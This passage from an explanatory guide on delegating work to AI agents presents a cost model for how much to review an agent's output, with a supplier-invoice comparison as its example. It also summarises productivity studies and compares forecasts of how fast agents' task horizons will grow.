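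Part of the collection needed much less of that work. OpenAI had written 300 of the main results in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Signal Desk puts this at about 42% of the manuscripts. Lean would have rejected an argument that depended on a wrong sign, however well the paper read. A person still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the paper's theorem, but only has to read that statement and its definitions, not the whole proof. Readers have to follow the arguments for the other results themselves.

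The withdrawals also suggest that human reviewers should begin with the work that other parts depend on. Checking the manuscript that two others relied on decided the outcome for all three, while checking one of the dependent papers in isolation might have found nothing wrong. In the invoice project, everything else depends on the table, so an hour spent checking it is more useful than an hour spent on the memo.

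No program can prove that a company should stay with Alder, but the manager can write checks for the mechanical parts of the question once and run them every quarter. The table should contain exactly 48 invoices. Its total for each supplier should equal the company's payments to that supplier, after allowing for credit notes and unpaid bills. No two invoices from one supplier should share a date and an amount. That last check would have flagged the November copy on Friday afternoon, whatever invoice number the text recognition had read.

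## Deciding how much to delegate and how much to check

Every check takes the manager's time, and enough checks would take as much time as the agent saves. A simple model of this tradeoff helps the manager decide whether to delegate the project at all and how long to spend on the review.

### A cost model

The model adds up the hours that a delegated project costs on average, including those lost when a mistake gets through:

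expected cost = b + r + (1 − p)dH + (1 − p)(1 − d)L

| Symbol | Meaning | Invoice project |
|---|---|---|
| H | Hours to do the work oneself | 4 |
| b | Hours to write or update the brief | 0.3 |
| r | Hours to review the result | 0.5 |
| p | The agent's chance of success | 70% |
| d | Share of failures that the review catches | 70% to 100% |
| L | Cost of a missed failure, in hours | 30 |

The manager always spends time writing the brief and reviewing the work. If the agent fails and the review catches the failure, the manager does the job by hand, which takes H hours. If the review misses the failure, the company loses L.

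All of these inputs are assumptions. The 70% chance of success is the middle of the range given earlier for ordinary work with someone available to answer questions. Thirty hours at $60 an hour is $1,800, about what the company would lose in a year by buying 50,000 one-dollar boxes from a supplier that charges 3.6% more.

| Review | Brief and review | Redoing caught failures | Missed failures | Total hours |
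|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0 | 9.0 | 9.3 |
| Half an hour, catches everything | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Half an hour, catches 70% | 0.8 | 0.84 | 2.7 | 4.34 |
| One hour, catches 90% | 1.3 | 1.08 | 0.9 | 3.28 |

Doing the comparison by hand takes 4 hours. Delegating it takes half as long if the review catches every failure, but slightly longer than doing it by hand if a half-hour review misses three failures in ten. Adding a second half hour of review makes delegation worthwhile again.

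In general, extra review saves (1 − p)(L − H) hours multiplied by the increase in d. Here, half an hour of extra review saves 0.3 × 26 × 0.2 = 1.56 hours. If the agent succeeded more than about 90% of the time, the extra review would take more time than it saved. Managers can therefore spend less time reviewing the work of better agents, provided they have evidence of the higher success rate on this kind of project.

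### Which inputs matter most

Starting from the 4.34-hour case, the next table changes one input at a time:

| Input | Range | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a missed failure (L) | 10 to 100 hours | 2.5 to 10.6 |
| Share of failures caught (d) | 90% to 50% | 2.8 to 5.9 |
| Chance of success (p) | 80% to 60% | 3.2 to 5.5 |
| Brief (b) | 0.15 to 0.6 hours | 4.2 to 4.6 |

L matters most, because few people could estimate it to within a factor of ten. But the manager only needs to know whether it is above or below a threshold. Delegation beats doing the work by hand if L is below about 26 hours with the half-hour review, or below 54 hours with the one-hour review.

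L is also the input that the manager can sometimes change without modifying the agent. Signing with the new supplier for three months instead of a year might cut L to a quarter of its value, which would reduce the 4.34 hours to 2.3.

The chance of success depends partly on whether the manager is there to answer questions. If they leave on Friday without answering any, the chance is about 40%, by the earlier estimate, and the project takes 5.3 hours even with the longer review. Spending a few minutes on the missing invoice and the doubtful product names saves about two hours.

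People probably overestimate d. In *From Review to Reuse*, a 2026 experiment, participants judged whether an agent had completed a task. They were right in 7 of 23 sessions with the usual chat record, and in 15 of 23 when they could inspect each stage of the work with its inputs and outputs. The sample is small, and the rates don't measure d directly because correct judgments include approvals of good work. Even so, 70% looks optimistic for someone who only reads the agent's account.

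### What the model leaves out

A reviewer can also reject correct work. If f is the share of good work rejected, redoing that work adds pfH on average. A manager who wrongly rejected and redid one good memo in ten would spend an extra 17 minutes on average. METR's maintainers turned down 32% of changes that their own projects had already accepted, and that rate would add nearly an hour.

Two other simplifications make delegation look worse than it is. The manager rarely has to redo everything, because they can send the memo back and say what is wrong. If a repair took one hour instead of four, the total with a one-hour review would be 2.5 hours instead of 3.3. The model also assumes that the manager's own work is perfect. If they had a 5% chance of missing an equally serious mistake of their own, doing the job by hand would take 5.5 hours on average, including the time lost to mistakes.

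The model leaves out the cost of running the agent, the time spent answering its questions, and what the manager would have learned about the suppliers by doing the comparison personally. It also gives only an average. With the half-hour review, 9% of projects end in a missed failure, so a manager who runs the comparison every quarter would act on a wrong memo about once every three years, or about once every eight years with the longer review. A company that could not survive the mistake should use those odds rather than the average.

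### OpenAI's calculation for office work

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, made a similar calculation at OpenAI. Their benchmark consists of tasks from 44 occupations, and experts compare a model's work with a professional's without being told which is which. On 220 of the tasks, a professional needed 404 minutes on average to do the work, and an expert needed 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. Someone who tries the model once, and does the job by hand if the result isn't good enough, can expect to spend:

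M + R + (1 − w)H

Counting only running time, GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the professionals, but experts rated its work better than the professional's in 39% of attempts. With the time for review and redoing work included, using GPT-5 made professionals only 1.12 times as fast. Having it try again until a result was good enough raised this to 1.39 times. The older GPT-4o, whose work was rated better in 12.5% of attempts, would have slowed people down.

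Current agents would do better than GPT-5, but the formula limits how much faster the work can get. Even if the model always succeeded, the expert would still spend 109 minutes on review, so the work would be about 3.6 times as fast. Speeding it up further would require quicker or fewer reviews.

In the invoice model's terms, this calculation sets d to 100% and both b and L to zero. It assumes that somebody has already written a full brief and that the reviewer catches every failure. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it omits the harm from catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis. Experts rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's losing attempts as catastrophic, or at most about 2% of all its attempts. The time saved was 43 minutes a task, so if reviewers missed all the catastrophic mistakes, an average loss of about 40 hours from each would cancel the saving.

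But the standard for success was strict. Experts most often rated the losing attempts "acceptable but subpar", and considered only about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. If people redid only those, the work would be about 2.2 times as fast, instead of 1.12 times. A manager who needs correct numbers and doesn't mind a plain layout is closer to the 2.2 case.

### Measured effects on working time

People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial, of 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to shorten the work by 24%. The work took 19% longer with AI,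 but afterwards they still believed AI had shortened it by 20%.

The slowdown result is out of date because most of the developers used a code editor with older models, Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The finding that their own estimates were off by 39 percentage points is more lasting.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks with AI took 18% less time among developers who returned from the first trial and 4% less among new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants left out tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who did other work while an agent ran found it hard to say how long a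 task had taken.

METR concluded that the true saving was probably larger, but that the data were very weak evidence of its size. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates an overall speedup of 6%, or about 20% under assumptions chosen to favor a high estimate.

Surveys give much larger numbers. In spring 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median answer was that AI made them 3 times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The gains in speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a non-urgent interactive dashboard. METR could inspect public work from two of the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains.

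Self-reports can also leave out other people's time. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of one company, respondents reported a median saving of 9 hours a week. The question didn't cover time spent on colleagues' AI-generated material. Among those who described how they lost time, 18% named checking the output, which sometimes took more time than the agent had saved.

The newest field studies measure finished work instead. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) covers tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026 and estimates that those who adopted the agents merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. Adoption was voluntary, so the estimate depends on how well the study accounts for differences between engineers who chose to adopt the agents and those who didn't.

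*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain at a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. The study followed 802 of the company's developers until April 2026, and output per developer roughly doubled. The study compared each developer with their own earlier record and with colleagues in the same month, and attributed a gain of about 1.5 times to AI. That gain went mostly to heavy users and to newer code, while light users gained nothing.

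Developers did not work shorter weeks, as far as the records show. They were active on 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1, and off-hours activity rose from 7% to 11%. The company set no limits on AI spending, so its gains are probably near the upper end of what others could expect. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 productivity papers, finds no consistent effect and includes only six long-term studies, so it is hard to tell how typical these figures are.

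### When one person directs several agents

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. That is nearly 25 hours of agent running time for each eight-hour day, more than anyone can follow in that time. Before June, it was less than eight hours.

The cost model gives a rough limit for projects like the supplier comparison. With the one-hour review, each project takes 2.4 hours of the manager's time for the brief, the review and the occasional redo, so the manager can handle 3.4 in an eight-hour day. An agent that finished one an hour could produce eight, so a second agent would only add to the projects waiting for review. If each project ran for ten hours, the manager could keep about four going at once. The useful number of agents therefore depends on how long they can run compared with how much of the manager's time each project needs.

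Reviewing less is an easy way to shorten the queue. If the manager went back to half-hour reviews, they could handle 4.9 projects a day instead of 3.4 and would look almost 50% more productive. But the expected time lost to missed failures would triple, from 0.9 to 2.7 hours per project, and that time would be lost later, possibly by somebody else.

Something like this happened at the company with the doubling target. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. AI reviewers covered much of the rest. Pull requests written with AI took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge, even after He and colleagues accounted for their size.

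The lighter review did no obvious damage. The share of changes that developers reversed did not rise, though that measure misses slow harm such as code that nobody understands. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) finds that agents' changes to open-source projects needed no more follow-up work per line than people's. This may be because the agents wrote conservative code or because people gave them well-defined jobs. The study also finds that the best and worst agents differed far more from each other than agents as a group differed from people, so a reviewer could reasonably spend less time checking an agent with a good record.

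Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. Among those who could compare, 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews than before AI-written code, and 22% found it easier. Nearly half said they now more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted.

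Adding AI reviewers doesn't seem to be enough to help people keep up with reviews. Most respondents said AI made their reviews faster and better, but those who used it had no less trouble keeping up than those who didn't. This may be because overloaded people are more likely to turn to it. Respondents found it most helpful to use strategies such as giving review more time and resources and making authors check their work before submitting it. Newman and colleagues recommend that authors use an AI reviewer to revise their changes before submitting them.

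Someone working alone with agents can apply the same idea by requiring evidence with each result. They can also keep the review queue short by reviewing each project before starting the next.

### Choosing how much to check

Managers can usually decide how much to delegate and check by considering how much harm a missed error would do and how easy the work is to check, even if they can't put numbers on either. The supplier comparison belongs in the middle row because its arithmetic is easy to check, but checking the product matches takes someone who knows the products.

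| If an error gets through | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| It costs less than redoing the work | Delegate, run automatic checks and look at a small sample | Delegate if a rough answer will do, and label it as unchecked |
| It is expensive, but people can put it right | Delegate, and compare the key results with an independent source | Delegate the parts that someone can check, answer questions during the run, and make the final judgment personally |
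| Nobody can undo it | Let the agent prepare the work, check all of it, and have a person take the final action | Do the work by hand, and use the agent only for a second opinion |

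## Planning for longer projects: how fast reach may grow

A manager who sets up a routine for delegating to agents has to guess how long it will stay useful. Stopping to review every small step will soon waste time if the length of projects agents can handle grows tenfold in a year, but the manager will still need those reviews in 2028 if agents' reliability on ordinary work barely improves.

### The arithmetic

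If a horizon doubles every D months, then after m months:

future horizon = present horizon × 2^(m/D)

METR's latest estimate of the doubling time D is 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would double 3.33 times in a year, a tenfold increase. At METR's original estimate of seven months, it would grow 3.3-fold. The table starts from the 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues report for the best public models on checkable tasks.

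| | November 2026 | November 2027, doubling every 7 months | November 2027, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 27 hours | 89 hours | 272 hours |
| The same in one-hour steps | 27 | 89 | 272 |
| The same in 20-minute steps | 81 | 266 | 816 |
| 80% horizon | 2.7 to 7 hours | 9 to 22 hours | 27 to 68 hours |

The last row, which is more useful for most people, assumes that the curve keeps one of the two shapes used earlier for the invoice project. With fast growth, an agent could by late 2027 finish a 20-hour project, the longest in the range of 5 to 20 steps, at least four times in five. With slow growth, it could reach that rate by then only if the steeper of the two curves is right.

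Ordinary assignments start from a much lower point. On work that OpenAI's researchers delegated, the unaided 50% horizon was about 2.2 hours in October and had been doubling every five months. Another year at that rate would bring it to about 12 hours and raise the invoice project's unaided chance of success from about 40% to about two-thirds. These estimates are rough because the trend is based on only two data points.

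All of these figures extrapolate beyond what anyone has tested. Nguyen and Fithian showed that a tenfold increase can be easy in one part of the range and hard in another. The longest tasks in their data took about 30 hours.

### Why more hours need not mean more steps

A manager could divide a 272-hour project into 20 steps of nearly 14 hours each, which would be more practical to supervise than 816 steps of 20 minutes. By the compounding formula, an agent with an even chance of finishing the project can average one uncorrected error in 29 steps if there are 20 steps, but only one in about 1,200 if there are 816. The work is equally hard either way, and the number of steps depends mostly on how often somebody wants to check it.

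Long projects also divide more easily than short ones. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, because each action depends on what the last one revealed, but in a month of software work they can write a design, split it into parts and build the parts at the same time. Cotra suspects that many projects of several months are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, agents that can consistently finish 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of almost any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who never see the whole might take two months.

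Suppose the finance manager's company wants the same comparison for 20 kinds of supplies. This would take a person 80 hours, but it consists of 20 separate 4-hour jobs, and an agent that can attempt one can attempt them all today. At a 40% unaided success rate, about eight of the 20 memos would be right, and the manager would have to find out which ones. A longer horizon helps more when later work depends on earlier work, for example if the agent uses its comparison to draft offers, reads the suppliers' replies and then revises the ranking.

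### The case for continued fast growth

The trend has continued for years, even as the main source of gains has shifted from bigger models and more text toward reinforcement learning. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee notes that GPT-2, a model from 2019, could complete tasks that took a person about two seconds. Going from two seconds to 27 hours takes between 15 and 16 doublings, or one every six months on average.

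The estimated doubling time has also been shrinking. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. METR's estimate of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is shorter still. Changes in the task set may explain some of the decrease, but anyone who expected growth to slow soon would have been wrong at each of these points.

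Cotra's January 2026 forecast is the best-known underestimate of the trend. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In March, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the longest horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

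That correction may have gone too far. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the January median and well short of 100 hours. Neither forecast can be scored properly against it. The forecasts concerned tasks like those in METR's old set, which can't measure horizons that long, and the new figure comes from a harder set. Still, the episode is weaker evidence of a habit of underestimating AI than it seemed in March.

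Reach may also grow fast because AI now helps to build AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

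In November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel began predicting faster AI progress. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), Patel recalls thinking earlier in the year that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's sudden success in mathematics, which included solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours.

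Patel argues that current models' skills would be worth more to AI companies than to mathematicians. The models are strongest at well-defined problems that reward persistence and knowledge of many fields, and weaker at inventing new theories. That weakness is a serious limitation in mathematics, because mathematicians mostly want understanding. AI companies mostly want a training method that measurably works, whether or not anyone understands why.

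The most aggressive of these forecasts comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predict when AI will become a "superhuman AI researcher". At that point, a company would rather have AI alone than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All of the forecasters think this will probably happen in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They used several methods:

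| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate for Anthropic | February 2027 (median) |
| A straight-line extrapolation of AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The rows draw on overlapping evidence from a few companies, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest influence on their forecasts, so the forecasts rest largely on evidence the public can't see. Staff estimates are also unreliable, as METR's trials of developers showed.

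The group has made errors in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. By April, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) had begun moving their forecasts for automated coding earlier, with Kokotajlo's going from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, even their fastest model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much in November as METR's report implies. The forecasters have been open about these misses, but a method whose forecast was so far off after three months can't support a precise date.

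### The case for slower growth in usable reach

The recent speedup may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay written after METR's January revision, attributes much of the acceleration since 2024 to reinforcement learning, which companies could scale up quickly while it used only a small part of their computing power. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of a company's computing power, two tenfold increases bring it to 100%, and after that it can grow only as fast as the company adds chips. The essay therefore predicts a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027.

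METR's November estimate shows no sign of that slowdown at 50% success, but the evidence at 80% is more mixed. One commenter on the essay observed that 80% horizons had jumped with the first reasoning models and then returned to their older, slower growth rate. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon also grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted, which is one reason Naam distrusts those extrapolations. An agent can get better at occasionally finishing very long tasks without becoming much more dependable on ordinary ones.

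Progress may also be narrower than the trend suggests. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. It warns that progress may not have accelerated as much on work that is harder to check. Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. Training by trial and error needs many results, and choices that take this long to judge provide very few.

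Patel answers a version of this objection in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Cindy Wu had argued that defining a good metric is most of the work of building general AI, and that AI can't improve on a metric nobody has defined. Patel replies that AI research already has good metrics, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. That answer is reasonable for AI research, but it doesn't help a finance manager deciding whether to leave a supplier, because that question has no such metric. Patel accepts that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, but expects office work to benefit later, once AI research has produced more general models.

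Running costs are also rising. According to Patel, the heaviest tenth of agent users among OpenAI's researchers went from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Udinmwen reported up to $23,000 a day in November, which would pay for 115 hours of a specialist's time at $200 an hour. The median researcher used only a little over $600 a day in mid-August at OpenAI's public prices, according to 龙 in *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*.

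Agents can be good value even when their bills are high. In TasteVal, an attempt with Claude Opus 5.5 cost far less than one by a human expert. But if an agent succeeds half the time, each success takes two runs on average, and a failed 270-hour project wastes far more money than a failed 4-hour one. Many companies would run out of budget before projects became too long for the agent to complete.

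Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts the feedback loop. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The two disagree mainly about whether better AI can keep finding much better ways to use a fixed supply of chips and data, so that years of progress fit into months. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence for such a long-lasting loop.

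In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) breaks the loop into three links: more capable models must supply more research labor, the extra labor must produce more research even with the same number of chips, and the extra research must produce more capable models. Davidson thinks METR's report greatly strengthens the case for the first link. If progress has doubled without a chip shortage, the strictest versions of the bottleneck argument are wrong. But a shortage could still appear later, when agents can propose far more experiments than the company has chips to run.

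Erdil expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. A manager who accepts the 2040 date should still expect agents to become considerably more useful next year.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the speed at which organizations adopt AI, rather than the ability of the models, limits how fast it changes work. Organizations are slow to adopt consequential uses, they argue, because they need evidence that the results are safe. They compare AI with electricity, which did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after the first central power station, partly because factories had to reorganize around it. Checking also imposes a limit, as the GDPval calculation showed, because experts would still have to review a model's work even if it never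 failed.

Codex users have quickly moved to longer requests, but very few of OpenAI's individual users use Codex. This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Their argument is also consistent with METR's trend continuing without slowing, because a longer horizon doesn't by itself make a company willing to act on the result.

### Measurements that could separate the two views

Most people on both sides of the dispute expect a longer 50% horizon on checkable tasks, so reaching one won't settle it. Horizons will also become harder to measure as they lengthen. Lee calculates that timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, and that many programmers would have to quit their jobs to take part. Public models would reach a 160-hour horizon around August 2027 if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or around May 2028 if it doubles every seven months.

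The rate of unaided success on real work would be more informative. In OpenAI's October data, agents succeeded unaided on 35% of tasks of 4 to 8 hours. Assuming the curve relating success to task length keeps its shape, the rate will be about 70% in October 2027 if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or about 54% if it doubles every seven months. The comparison works only if the mix of tasks stays fixed. The rate could understate the improvement if researchers hand over harder jobs each month, or overstate it if they learn to avoid the agent's weak spots.

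The 80% horizon is a stricter test of usefulness than the 50% horizon. On OpenAI's delegated tasks it was about 16 minutes in October. A year of fast growth would raise it to about 2.7 hours, and a year of slow growth to about 52 minutes. If it stayed under half an hour while METR's 50% horizon passed 200 hours, the sceptics would be right about usable reach even though METR's trend had continued. Horizons at 90% or 95% would be even more useful for judging work that nobody intends to check closely, but measuring them requires many more short tasks and very clean data.

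Success is hardest to measure where feedback comes late. It needs its own test because models' speed and the quality of their work can improve at very different rates. At the rates TasteVal measured, the models' speed relative to experts would grow 16-fold in a year, but the quality of their final results would grow only 1.8-fold. Kirgis and colleagues had agents write whole research papers. A fair test would repeat that experiment with more papers, and with graders who didn't know which ones an AI had written. Rising grades would support Patel. If agents wrote papers ten times as fast but the papers were still rejected, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor.

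The finance manager can run a small version of the first test by saving ten finished projects, each with its original files and a verified result, and having each new agent attempt the same ten without help. The results show whether the progress reported in the news holds for this office's work. A rise from four successes to five could easily be luck, but a rise from four to nine probably isn't.

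### What changes for people who delegate

Both views imply that people will make fewer decisions about individual steps. This shift is already well advanced in programming, where Claude Code users let the agent make most decisions about how to do the work. The views differ on how quickly the shift will spread and how much of the result people will still have to check.

If growth stays fast, people will review more work at a time. Checking a 40-hour project every four hours takes ten checks. Checking it every 20 hours takes only two, but an early mistake can then spoil 20 hours of work before anyone sees it. The payment record or verified product list that reveals such a mistake becomes more valuable, because the manager can use it on a project of any length. Detailed instructions for each step become less useful, since the next agent may not need them.

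If usable reach grows slowly, the checkpoints in the invoice project will be worth keeping for years. The company would gain more from teaching people to write briefs and spot bad matches than from waiting for a better agent. It would also need to keep some staff doing the work by hand, because people who have never compared suppliers will struggle to review a comparison.

Choosing the goal matters more in either case, because an agent that can work for 200 hours can waste them all on the wrong question. OpenAI describes a similar division of work at the company, in which agents do more of the coding and experiments, while people set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI also warns in the same report that the tasks hardest to automate may take up more of researchers' time and become the next bottleneck.

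OpenAI reports strong progress toward its goal of building an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. METR's 50% horizon would by then be about 130 hours at the slow rate and 590 at the fast one, or about three to 15 weeks of full-time work. Even at the lower figure, supervisors would be judging weeks of research at a time. Neither figure shows whether the target is realistic, because a researcher also has to choose worthwhile questions, which time horizons don't measure.

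A public dispute arose in November 2026 over how much authority people should eventually give up to AI. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. It also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke in favor of keeping people in charge, without naming Anthropic.

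Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favors surrendering free will and said AI should stay subject to democratic processes. He distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

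A supplier comparison is a task in Amodei's sense, and Altman's and Wang's statements don't rule out delegating it. The boundary is less clear for a level-5 agent that compares suppliers every year and places the orders itself. Each order is a task, but after a few years nobody at the company may remember deciding that price should count for more than a long relationship with a supplier.
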